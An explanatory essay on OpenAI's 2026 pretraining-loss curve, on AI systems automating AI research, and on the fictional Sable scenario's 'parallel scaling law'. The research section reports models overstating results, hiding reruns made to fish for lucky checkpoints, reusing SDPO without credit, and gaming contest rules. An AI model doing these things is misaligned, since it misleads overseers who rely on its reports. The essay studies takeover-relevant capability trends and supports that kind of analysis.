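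Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. From February to November, the steeper line drops by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

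However, the old rate was unusually slow. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss dropped by about 0.08 in roughly a year. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI's next models did not build on it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only got back to about the level of GPT-4.5.

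The flat stretch is partly because OpenAI reused its pretrained models. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of the company's products as modifications of one another, built on a few base models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, so GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably have almost the same loss. If so, the 13 points represent fewer than 13 separate pretraining runs, and the slope of the first line depends on only a handful of them.

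The speedup is smaller if we count only the models that set a new record. Loss fell by 0.034 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.116 in the next 20 months or so, which is about four times as fast.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

In the power law L(C) = E + A × C^(−b), compute that grows by the same factor every year removes the same fraction of the reducible loss every year. The reducible part keeps shrinking, so the yearly fall shrinks too:

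yearly rate of fall = b × g × (L − E)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute grows each year, so it is 1.41 when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. To keep the loss falling at a constant rate, let alone a faster one, compute must grow ever faster or methods must improve.

OpenAI has not published the irreducible loss E for its test code, so this estimate assumes it is 0.6. It also assumes an exponent of 0.18, which the corrected 2022 formula implies if developers divide compute well between model size and data. Each year of normal growth in compute would then remove about 22 percent of the reducible loss. Starting from 0.90, the loss would fall by 0.067 in the first year, 0.052 in the second and 0.040 in the third. OpenAI's actual loss fell more slowly than this before 2026 and more than twice as fast afterwards.

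The same formula shows roughly how much OpenAI must have gained. The table assumes the loss fell from about 0.90 at the end of 2025 to 0.76. Its first row uses the 2020 law, which has no irreducible loss and a smaller exponent. The last column gives the loss OpenAI would have reached by November 2026 if it had increased its training compute 4.1-fold every year since GPT-4 and changed nothing else.

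| Irreducible loss | Exponent | Compute-equivalent gain, 0.90 to 0.76 | Loss in November 2026 after steady scaling from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 29 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 11 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 33 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.18 | 96 | 0.75 |

Compute normally grows about threefold in nine months, so something else must have contributed in 2026. But every figure in the last column is below 0.76, so on these assumptions a company that had scaled steadily since GPT-4 would already have a loss at least as low as OpenAI's without any new discovery. These numbers are imprecise, because the exponents come from ordinary text and may be wrong for code. Still, the fall in 2026 looks much less unusual when compared with the whole period since 2023 than with the flat period just before it.

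### A backlog after failed training runs

This fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* by gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's two lines meet at almost exactly that time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and then scaled up quickly on computing power it already had.

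gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model from the same pretraining run, came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was also time for one or more larger runs in between.

Two missed years of progress could also account for the sizes in the table. At 4.1 times a year, compute grows by a factor of about 17 in two years. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of research add a factor of 8. Together they give a factor of more than 130, which is more than any row needs. The eight-month estimate may be too optimistic, but even half of that total would be enough for three of the four rows.

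gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis. It does rest on an executive's description and on industry talk, since OpenAI has not published the compute behind these models or the results of the failed runs. Its clearest prediction is that the steep fall will end once the company has used up the backlog.

### More compute or better methods

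A company's compute can also jump when a new data center opens. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier forum post, forecast that the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company would be complete in 2026, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Such a campus could raise training compute in one step, but it seems unlikely to multiply it by 30 or 100 on its own unless the company had been using far less compute for pretraining than it could have.

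Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the chart that would help most here, one with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay further along the old curve, the cause would be more compute. If they lay on a parallel curve, reaching the same loss with a fixed fraction of the compute, the cause would be ordinary improvements. If they lay on a steeper curve, OpenAI would have found a better exponent, and its advantage would keep growing with scale. Only a steeper curve would be a new scaling law in the sense that matters for takeover stories, and OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes this case from the other two.

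One possible cause of the faster fall is a change in model design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more successive steps of computation before it writes anything. This could lower the loss for a given number of parameters. But the faster fall began with GPT-5.3, several models earlier, so looping is unlikely to be the whole cause unless the earlier models used it too.

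Better training data is another possible explanation, and perhaps a likelier one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, six years of improvement in data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of improvement in recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text is hard to interpret when the training data vary. These runs are far smaller than any at OpenAI. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, so OpenAI would have needed several years of such progress within 2026.

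Raschka thinks some future gains may come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. Changing the amount of code would have an especially strong effect on results from OpenAI's test, which consists of code.

### Help from AI systems

In 2026, AI systems were also doing a growing share of AI research, and the best evidence about the effect comes from Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated a twofold speedup, which fell to 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in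 late 2025.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already passed the threshold Anthropic set for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra worked on METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss but took no part in the Anthropic investigation.

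Even if AI systems had doubled the pace of pretraining research at OpenAI, the loss would have fallen by about 0.044 a year instead of 0.022. Something else would have to explain most of the increase to 0.156. Pachocki also expects the big gains to come later, forecasting an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. OpenAI could provide better evidence by listing the changes behind each new base model and saying who or what came up with them.

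### Could the break be a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. A small test set makes the exact values less reliable, but it is less likely to create a bend, because OpenAI tested every model on the same text, and an unrepresentative sample would tend to shift all their scores in the same direction.

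A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the comparison more. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. Its vocabulary was about twice as large, and critics worry that the published figures may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. An uncorrected switch would therefore make the newer models look worse and hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It cannot explain a sudden improvement two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

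Ord's more specific objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides evidence on this from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It measures the loss of their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrects for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one rather than another to predict ECI scores made little difference.

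That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Ivanov's models differ greatly in size, and size improves prediction of every kind of text, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. Each of the three sets was also a combination of three smaller data sets, and the correlations between individual data sets were not always as strong. OpenAI's test uses only one company's code. OpenAI could check this most simply by running the same 13 models on recent web text and seeing whether the bend is still there.

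### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and its lowest point is an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. According to METR's update to its earlier analysis, which Techkoll summarizes, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the preceding years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

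We would expect this if OpenAI's sharp bend came largely from catching up. An industry-wide cause, such as new chips or AI help with research, should have bent both curves. Anthropic's curve did bend slightly, so there may be some shared cause, but its effect is probably much weaker than OpenAI's figures alone suggest.

The sizes of the two falls can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Suppose one company's test text has 0.6 of irreducible loss per token and another's has 0.3. A model could then have a loss of 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second while being equally good at both. A fall of 0.1 can also represent different amounts of improvement, because loss per token, and any change in it, is larger when tokens are longer. It is safer to compare when each curve bends and how much steeper it becomes relative to its own past. A common test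 set would solve the problem, but the companies would have to agree on text that none of them had trained on.

### No matching break in capability

Techkoll reports that METR checked whether general capability had also begun to improve faster, and found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index, a similar score that METR compiles itself. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and OpenAI's loss was barely changing.

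Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a tentative explanation on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Models differ in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Both indexes let a model write as much as it needs, so either kind of improvement raises the score. In their explanation, most of the gains in OpenAI's models through 2025 came from better use of long reasoning, and more of the gains in 2026 came from pretraining.

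Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, a much faster fall in loss would have raised the ECI noticeably unless progress from other sources slowed at about the same time. That could happen, because researchers and chips used for pretraining are not available for reinforcement learning, but METR's explanation only works if the two changes roughly cancel out.

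Faster improvement at OpenAI would also not necessarily have raised the top ECI score, since according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's models have become the frontier. And nine months is not much data for an index that depends on a few record-setting models.

One test of METR's explanation is how well models do without writing out their reasoning. draganover collects evidence that models with lower base-model loss can do more without a chain of thought, and notes that OpenAI has published time horizons for its models working without one. If METR is right, those time horizons should have grown faster in 2026 even though the ECI did not. Such progress would also make the models harder to supervise, since they would do more of their work without writing it down.

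OpenAI made five years of progress in nine months of 2026 as measured by pretraining loss, but the ECI shows nothing unusual. The ECI is more relevant to a takeover scenario because it measures tasks that models complete. It may still miss some gains at the highest levels of ability, since benchmark problems with known answers are a poor guide to whether a model can prove new theorems.

In odd cases, loss can be completely unrelated to ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

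### Nine months before outsiders knew

The steeper fall began in February, but the public saw no figures for it until late November. OpenAI must have known sooner, because a developer can measure a model's loss during training. People who track the ECI would have seen nothing unusual in the meantime. Brockman's remark about Spud gave some outsiders a hint, but it included no numbers, and companies often describe their next model as a big step forward.

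OpenAI published the figures voluntarily. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought because the data give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to follow, and Anthropic did so within two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both included internal models, so outsiders learned the loss of their newest systems before release. A company that wanted to keep a sudden gain secret would presumably not publish a loss curve.

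Prompt publication also would not have shown what the new models could do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months on METR's steeper line, or about three years at the pre-2026 rate. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

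## Attempts to have AI systems discover training methods

Human researchers discovered the transformer, the pretraining scaling laws, chain-of-thought prompting and the training behind reasoning models. If AI systems could do this work, the next discovery might come sooner, and several might come within months of each other, as they do in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In direct tests in 2026, models did the engineering well but failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Even so, AI companies are giving AI systems a fast-growing share of research. The main dispute is whether a shortage of computing power will limit what these systems discover.

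### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from the paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't show where an attempt went wrong, so SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. A model that has seen the error message assigns different probabilities to the tokens of its failed attempt. SDPO trains the model to predict those probabilities without the message, which gives each token its own correction.

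Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method to improve on, with no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training slower, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods available to Sol. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed it did.

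Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models were not making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so a lucky run could be mistaken for an improvement. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. A human would have to check every result, which would offset some of the time saved.

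Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad early results. This failure is especially relevant to scaling discoveries because the model abandoned the right idea. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

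The test covers only one discovery, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. SDPO is a published success, selected from everything human researchers tried, and many capable people would also fail to beat a strong baseline on demand. The budget was also small. DeepSeek used about 49 times as many GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and R1. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own research, but say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

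### Open-ended questions and measurable ones

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on questions with no single score to improve. They gave the agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both projects. The agents had dropped their ambitious targets on the first day, never changed their approach, and ignored some instructions.

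Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who already have their own answer may judge a different one too harshly. But the result fits METR's experience with models that designed useless evaluations. In both cases, the models could carry out the work but had poor judgment about what was worth doing.

Models do much better when a program can score every attempt. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* examines the record of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to the record, AI systems helped with four recent improvements. One of the deeper human contributions was Muon, a new optimizer that cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. On a related task, an AI method made a GPU program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the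 task found that its strategy was very similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which three models tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Fable 5 led the contest and also exploited loopholes in the rules more than the other two models did. The organizers chose a small task because testing whether a model can create its own successor would cost far too much.

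A planned benchmark from OpenRSI, a research group, comes closer to the search for a new scaling law. In its sample pretraining task, agents try to improve on a human recipe across model sizes from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, using 18,432 H100 hours per run. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, the largest model needs about 21 times as much compute as the smallest. Over a range that wide, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would more than double, so the benchmark should detect a discovery of that size. OpenRSI has published the task only as a preview.

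### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. If the 26 percent refers to working time, and the rest of the work went no faster, Anthropic would complete this work about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74 percent, so the speedup could be higher.

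The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and such figures depend heavily on what they count. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that in June Anthropic had put the human share of decisions about direction in the single digits. That is hard to reconcile with 26 percent unless the two figures measure different things. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic's June statement also described Claude as handling incremental work between major paradigm shifts. A new scaling law would be one of those shifts, so even a large share of the incremental work would be weak evidence that Claude could find one.

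In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The group using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from about four months of model progress. OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

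### The comparison with mathematics

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki wrote in a November post that an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances, similar to the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. In his September essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he had already said he strongly expected, based on internal results, that progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems improve themselves.

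Mathematical proofs are much easier to check than results in AI research. Huxiu reports that mathematicians at Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language that lets a computer verify every line. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, and each failed attempt uses only the compute spent on thinking.

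Testing a new training method requires training models with it. Suppose one idea in a thousand is a major advance. Testing all thousand at 10^21 FLOP each takes 10^24 FLOP, about 1 percent of a training run of 10^26. If the advance only becomes visible at 10^24 FLOP, the search takes 10^27, as much as ten such runs. The results are also noisier than those from checking a proof, and a method that works at one scale may fail at another. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the same problem across science, where checking AI-generated ideas is becoming the bottleneck.

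The comparison still fits pretraining better than it fits most research. Loss on unseen text is a precise score that is fairly hard to cheat on, and small runs take little compute. *An Alien Mind* acknowledges that current training improves easily measured skills fastest, which should help models with this kind of work. Many modest pretraining improvements in quick succession therefore seem plausible in 2027, but it is less clear that they would include anything like the transformer.

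### The compute bottleneck

Once AI systems do the research, a company can get far more research labor by running more copies, but it can't quickly get more chips. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, as the transformer's seem to have done, then small experiments will miss them and large ones will be too few. Pachocki's essay gives this argument some support. It calls deep learning largely an experimental science whose large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI, and notes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. (That could partly be because companies with more chips also hire more researchers.)

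The argument matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through it using the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement helps produce the next one faster, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Past estimates of r may be too high because compute grew after each discovery, which made the discovery look more effective than it was.

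Davidson illustrates the size of the error with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson considers this a small correction, and argues that companies probably compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for growth in compute to inflate the result.

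On a logarithmic scale, though, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. That would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9, enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. So the correction matters unless r is well above 1. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it.

### Can small experiments find large gains?

Researchers can assess a method without testing it at full scale if they can extrapolate from smaller runs. Suppose a new method has a scaling exponent of 0.06 and the old one 0.05, but at 10^18 FLOP the new method's reducible loss is 10 percent higher. A researcher who tests only at that size will reject it. However, the gap shrinks to 7.5 percent at 10^19 FLOP and 5 percent at 10^20. If the trend continues, the new method pulls ahead at about 10^22 FLOP, and at 10^26 the old method would need nearly six times as much compute to match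 it. The three small runs together use less than 1 percent of the compute at which the curves cross.

This works only if the trend continues, and the 2020 advice on model size came from extending a trend in small models too far. It also fails if a method shows no promise at small scale. Chain-of-thought prompting made small models slightly worse and began to help LaMDA only at about 10^23 FLOP. OpenRSI's entire budget for a pretraining run is roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, so agents working within it could have missed that gain.

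Better judgment about which experiments to run would also save compute. Models have shown little of this judgment in tests so far, since those in Epoch AI's study wasted part of their budget on reruns. AI help with engineering is more certain to be useful, because a training script that runs twice as fast allows twice as many experiments on the same chips.

The best evidence on whether compute is already holding back research is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. In a simple model where experiments take up a fixed share s of research time and AI speeds up only the rest, the speedup cannot exceed 1/s, so a doubling means s is at most one half. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, including some that economists have endorsed. The doubling doesn't rule out a bottleneck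 that appears later, which Davidson has always found more plausible. If the speedup came from reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic late, as nostalgebraist suggests, it is weak evidence about either kind of bottleneck.

AI systems could make a discovery's effects more sudden even if people still make the discovery itself. *An Alien Mind* dates the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models to mid-2023. The o1 preview came out more than a year later. Much of the work in between was presumably engineering, the part of research that agents already do well. If agents cut that year to a few weeks, competitors would have much less time to notice the discovery and catch up before the first company used it at full scale.

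## "Parallel scaling": the imagined discovery in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks better the more machines it runs on at the same time. Researchers have worked on versions of this idea for years, and their systems improve with more machines, but in published tests the gains shrink quickly. For a scaling law to produce Sable, the gains would have to continue across hundreds of thousands of machines, far more than researchers have measured.

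### What the book gives Sable

The story starts when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. Galvanic then runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's technical passages. It accompanies a video retelling that leaves out the parallel scaling law.

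Sable has a long-term memory, so it can remember what it learns. It reasons mostly in neuralese, using vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of words. It also follows what Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. The book compares the result to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. The law comes from a new training method, and nobody knows in advance how capable Sable will be.

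The book's arithmetic is roughly right. At 100 vectors a second each, 200,000 GPUs produce 20 million vectors a second, or 1.15 trillion in 16 hours. A person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day produces about 70 million words a year. If each vector is worth one word, Sable's night equals about 16,400 years of human thought. Rounding the total down to one trillion vectors gives the book's figure of fourteen thousand years.

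Very little of this thinking is consecutive, however. Each GPU produces 5.76 million vectors overnight, which would take a person 30 days, so the fourteen thousand years are 200,000 separate months added together. If 200,000 people each spent a month on the Riemann hypothesis without talking, many of them would try the same first ideas. The parallel scaling law has to turn those months into something closer to one long line of thought, and we can't tell from the number of vectors whether that is possible.

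### Voting and sampling

The simplest way to use many machines on one problem is to run the same model many times. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) divides this process into two stages. The model first writes N independent solutions. A rule then combines them by taking the most common answer or having a separate verifier score each one.

Majority voting improved PaLM's results on grade-school math in 2022, but it only makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost never pick the right answer.

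Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the attempt with the highest score, can do much better if the verifier is reliable. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, 200,000 machines each making one attempt would have an 86 percent chance of solving it. If the model solves it once in a billion attempts, the chance falls to 0.02 percent.

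Mathematics suits this method well because a computer can check a formal proof, but most other work has no such check. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found a persistent gap between producing a right answer in parallel attempts and choosing it.

Attempts by the same model also tend to resemble each other. According to *OPE* (2026), gains level off early because separate solutions contain overlapping information. Having the model outline different approaches beforehand improved results, especially on the hardest problems.

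Training a model to think in parallel doesn't necessarily produce this variety. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 cases in which a trained model had split its reasoning into two paths, and found that the two often followed the same approach in different words. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trains a model on the whole process of writing, checking and revising solutions to programming problems, so that its training matches how people will use it.

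### Teams of agents

Agents that share their findings come closer to what the book describes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up GPU programs and formalizing proofs, and let teammates share notes in a forum. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69, and a team of ten sharing notes scored 79.

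The benefit did not keep growing with team size. On all four tasks tested with very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. Appointing one agent to assign the work made teams perform worse. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), where agents debated exam questions, accuracy rose with up to four agents and fell with more.

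Wang and colleagues use a simple formula to describe the gain from keeping the best of N attempts:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is the standard deviation. Going from 100 attempts to 200,000 raises the second term from about 3.0σ to 4.9σ, so 2,000 times as many machines add less than two standard deviations. The formula assumes scores follow a normal distribution, which was far from true on several of the tasks. Even so, when agents worked separately, the first 20 gave 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100.

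### The real parallel scaling law

A published scaling law has the same name as the book's imagined one. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) run P copies of the input through one model at the same time. Each copy gets its own short learned prefix, so the predictions differ, and a small added network sets the weight of each. The number of parameters hardly changes, but the compute grows about P-fold.

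They trained models with between 0.5 and 4.4 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 streams, and fitted this formula to the loss:

L = (A / (N × (k ln P + 1)))^α + E

N is the number of parameters, and k is 0.39 for code and 0.33 for general text. Running P streams therefore has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by k ln P + 1, which is 1.8 for eight streams on code. The benefit on coding tests was somewhat larger. A 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1 percent, about the same as a 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream.

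As the number of streams P rises from 8 to 200,000, ln P rises from 2.1 to 12.2 and the size multiplier rises from 1.8 to 5.8. Under this law, Sable would use 200,000 times the compute to perform like a model about six times as large. Galvanic would do far better to train the larger model. Matching the 117-fold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take about 10^129 streams, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

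This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefit has a ceiling when P is much larger than 8, and whether some method could make it grow faster than logarithmically.

Their theory helps explain why the gains are small. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of different streams, averaging P of them multiplies the reducible loss by

ρ + (1 − ρ) / P

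With no correlation, 200,000 streams would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 200,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they would only halve it, and eight streams would already cut it by 44 percent. The measured gain at eight streams implies a correlation of nearly 0.9, if α is 0.2 as in the version of the law in *EvoDuet* (2026). Such a high correlation is not surprising, since all the streams use the same parameters and so make many of the same mistakes.

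### Reasoning in vectors

Neuralese could let the machines share more information in each message. When an ordinary model writes a token, it reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a single choice from its vocabulary. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes an alternative called Coconut, which feeds the vector back into the model as the next input. One vector can in principle represent several possible next steps, so the model doesn't have to choose just one.

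A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 16,384 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 262,144 bits, about 15,000 times as much. How much of that capacity a model would use is unknown.

Evidence from existing systems is mixed. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) cites a theoretical result that one vector can encode several branches of a search, but its own measurements, from a different design that repeats layers, suggest that the model works more like a single program running forward. It also cites work showing that repeating layers too many times can worsen predictions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of Coconut and a related method, warns against treating visible patterns in the vectors as explanations of how the model reasons.

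A clearer benefit is lower memory use. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model that reasons by repeating a block of layers without writing anything. In a 24-layer model, the stored data for 64 written reasoning tokens takes two to three times as much memory as the repeated block.

Vector reasoning is not parallel in itself, because each vector depends on the one before. It may even partly bring back the LSTM's problem of sequential training, because the model's own vectors, unlike a training text, do not exist until the model computes them.

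Sharing thoughts between machines is a separate line of research. *BDH-CQ* (2026) distinguishes reasoning in vectors within one model from latent communication, in which agents pass their internal vectors directly to each other. Latent communication is probably the closest real work to the book's brains with shared memories.

A rough calculation shows how hard this would be at Sable's scale. At two bytes per number, one GPU's 100 vectors a second come to about 3.3 megabytes, which is easy to send. But to receive the vectors from all the others, each GPU would have to take in about 655 gigabytes a second, roughly 13 times what a 400-gigabit network connection can carry. It would also have to find the useful thoughts among 20 million new ones every second. Sable would therefore need to be very good at choosing what to share, what to ignore, and what to keep in long-term memory.

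### What a law would need to produce Sable

The gain has to grow much faster than a logarithm. The table compares the published law with three imaginary ones. For the imaginary laws, each number is how many times longer a single machine would have to think to get the same result. For the published law, it is how many times larger the model would have to be.

| Gain from M machines | M = 8 | M = 1,000 | M = 200,000 |
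|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to M | 8 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Square root of M | 2.8 | 32 | 447 |
| Fourth root of M | 1.7 | 5.6 | 21 |
| Chen and colleagues' law for code | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

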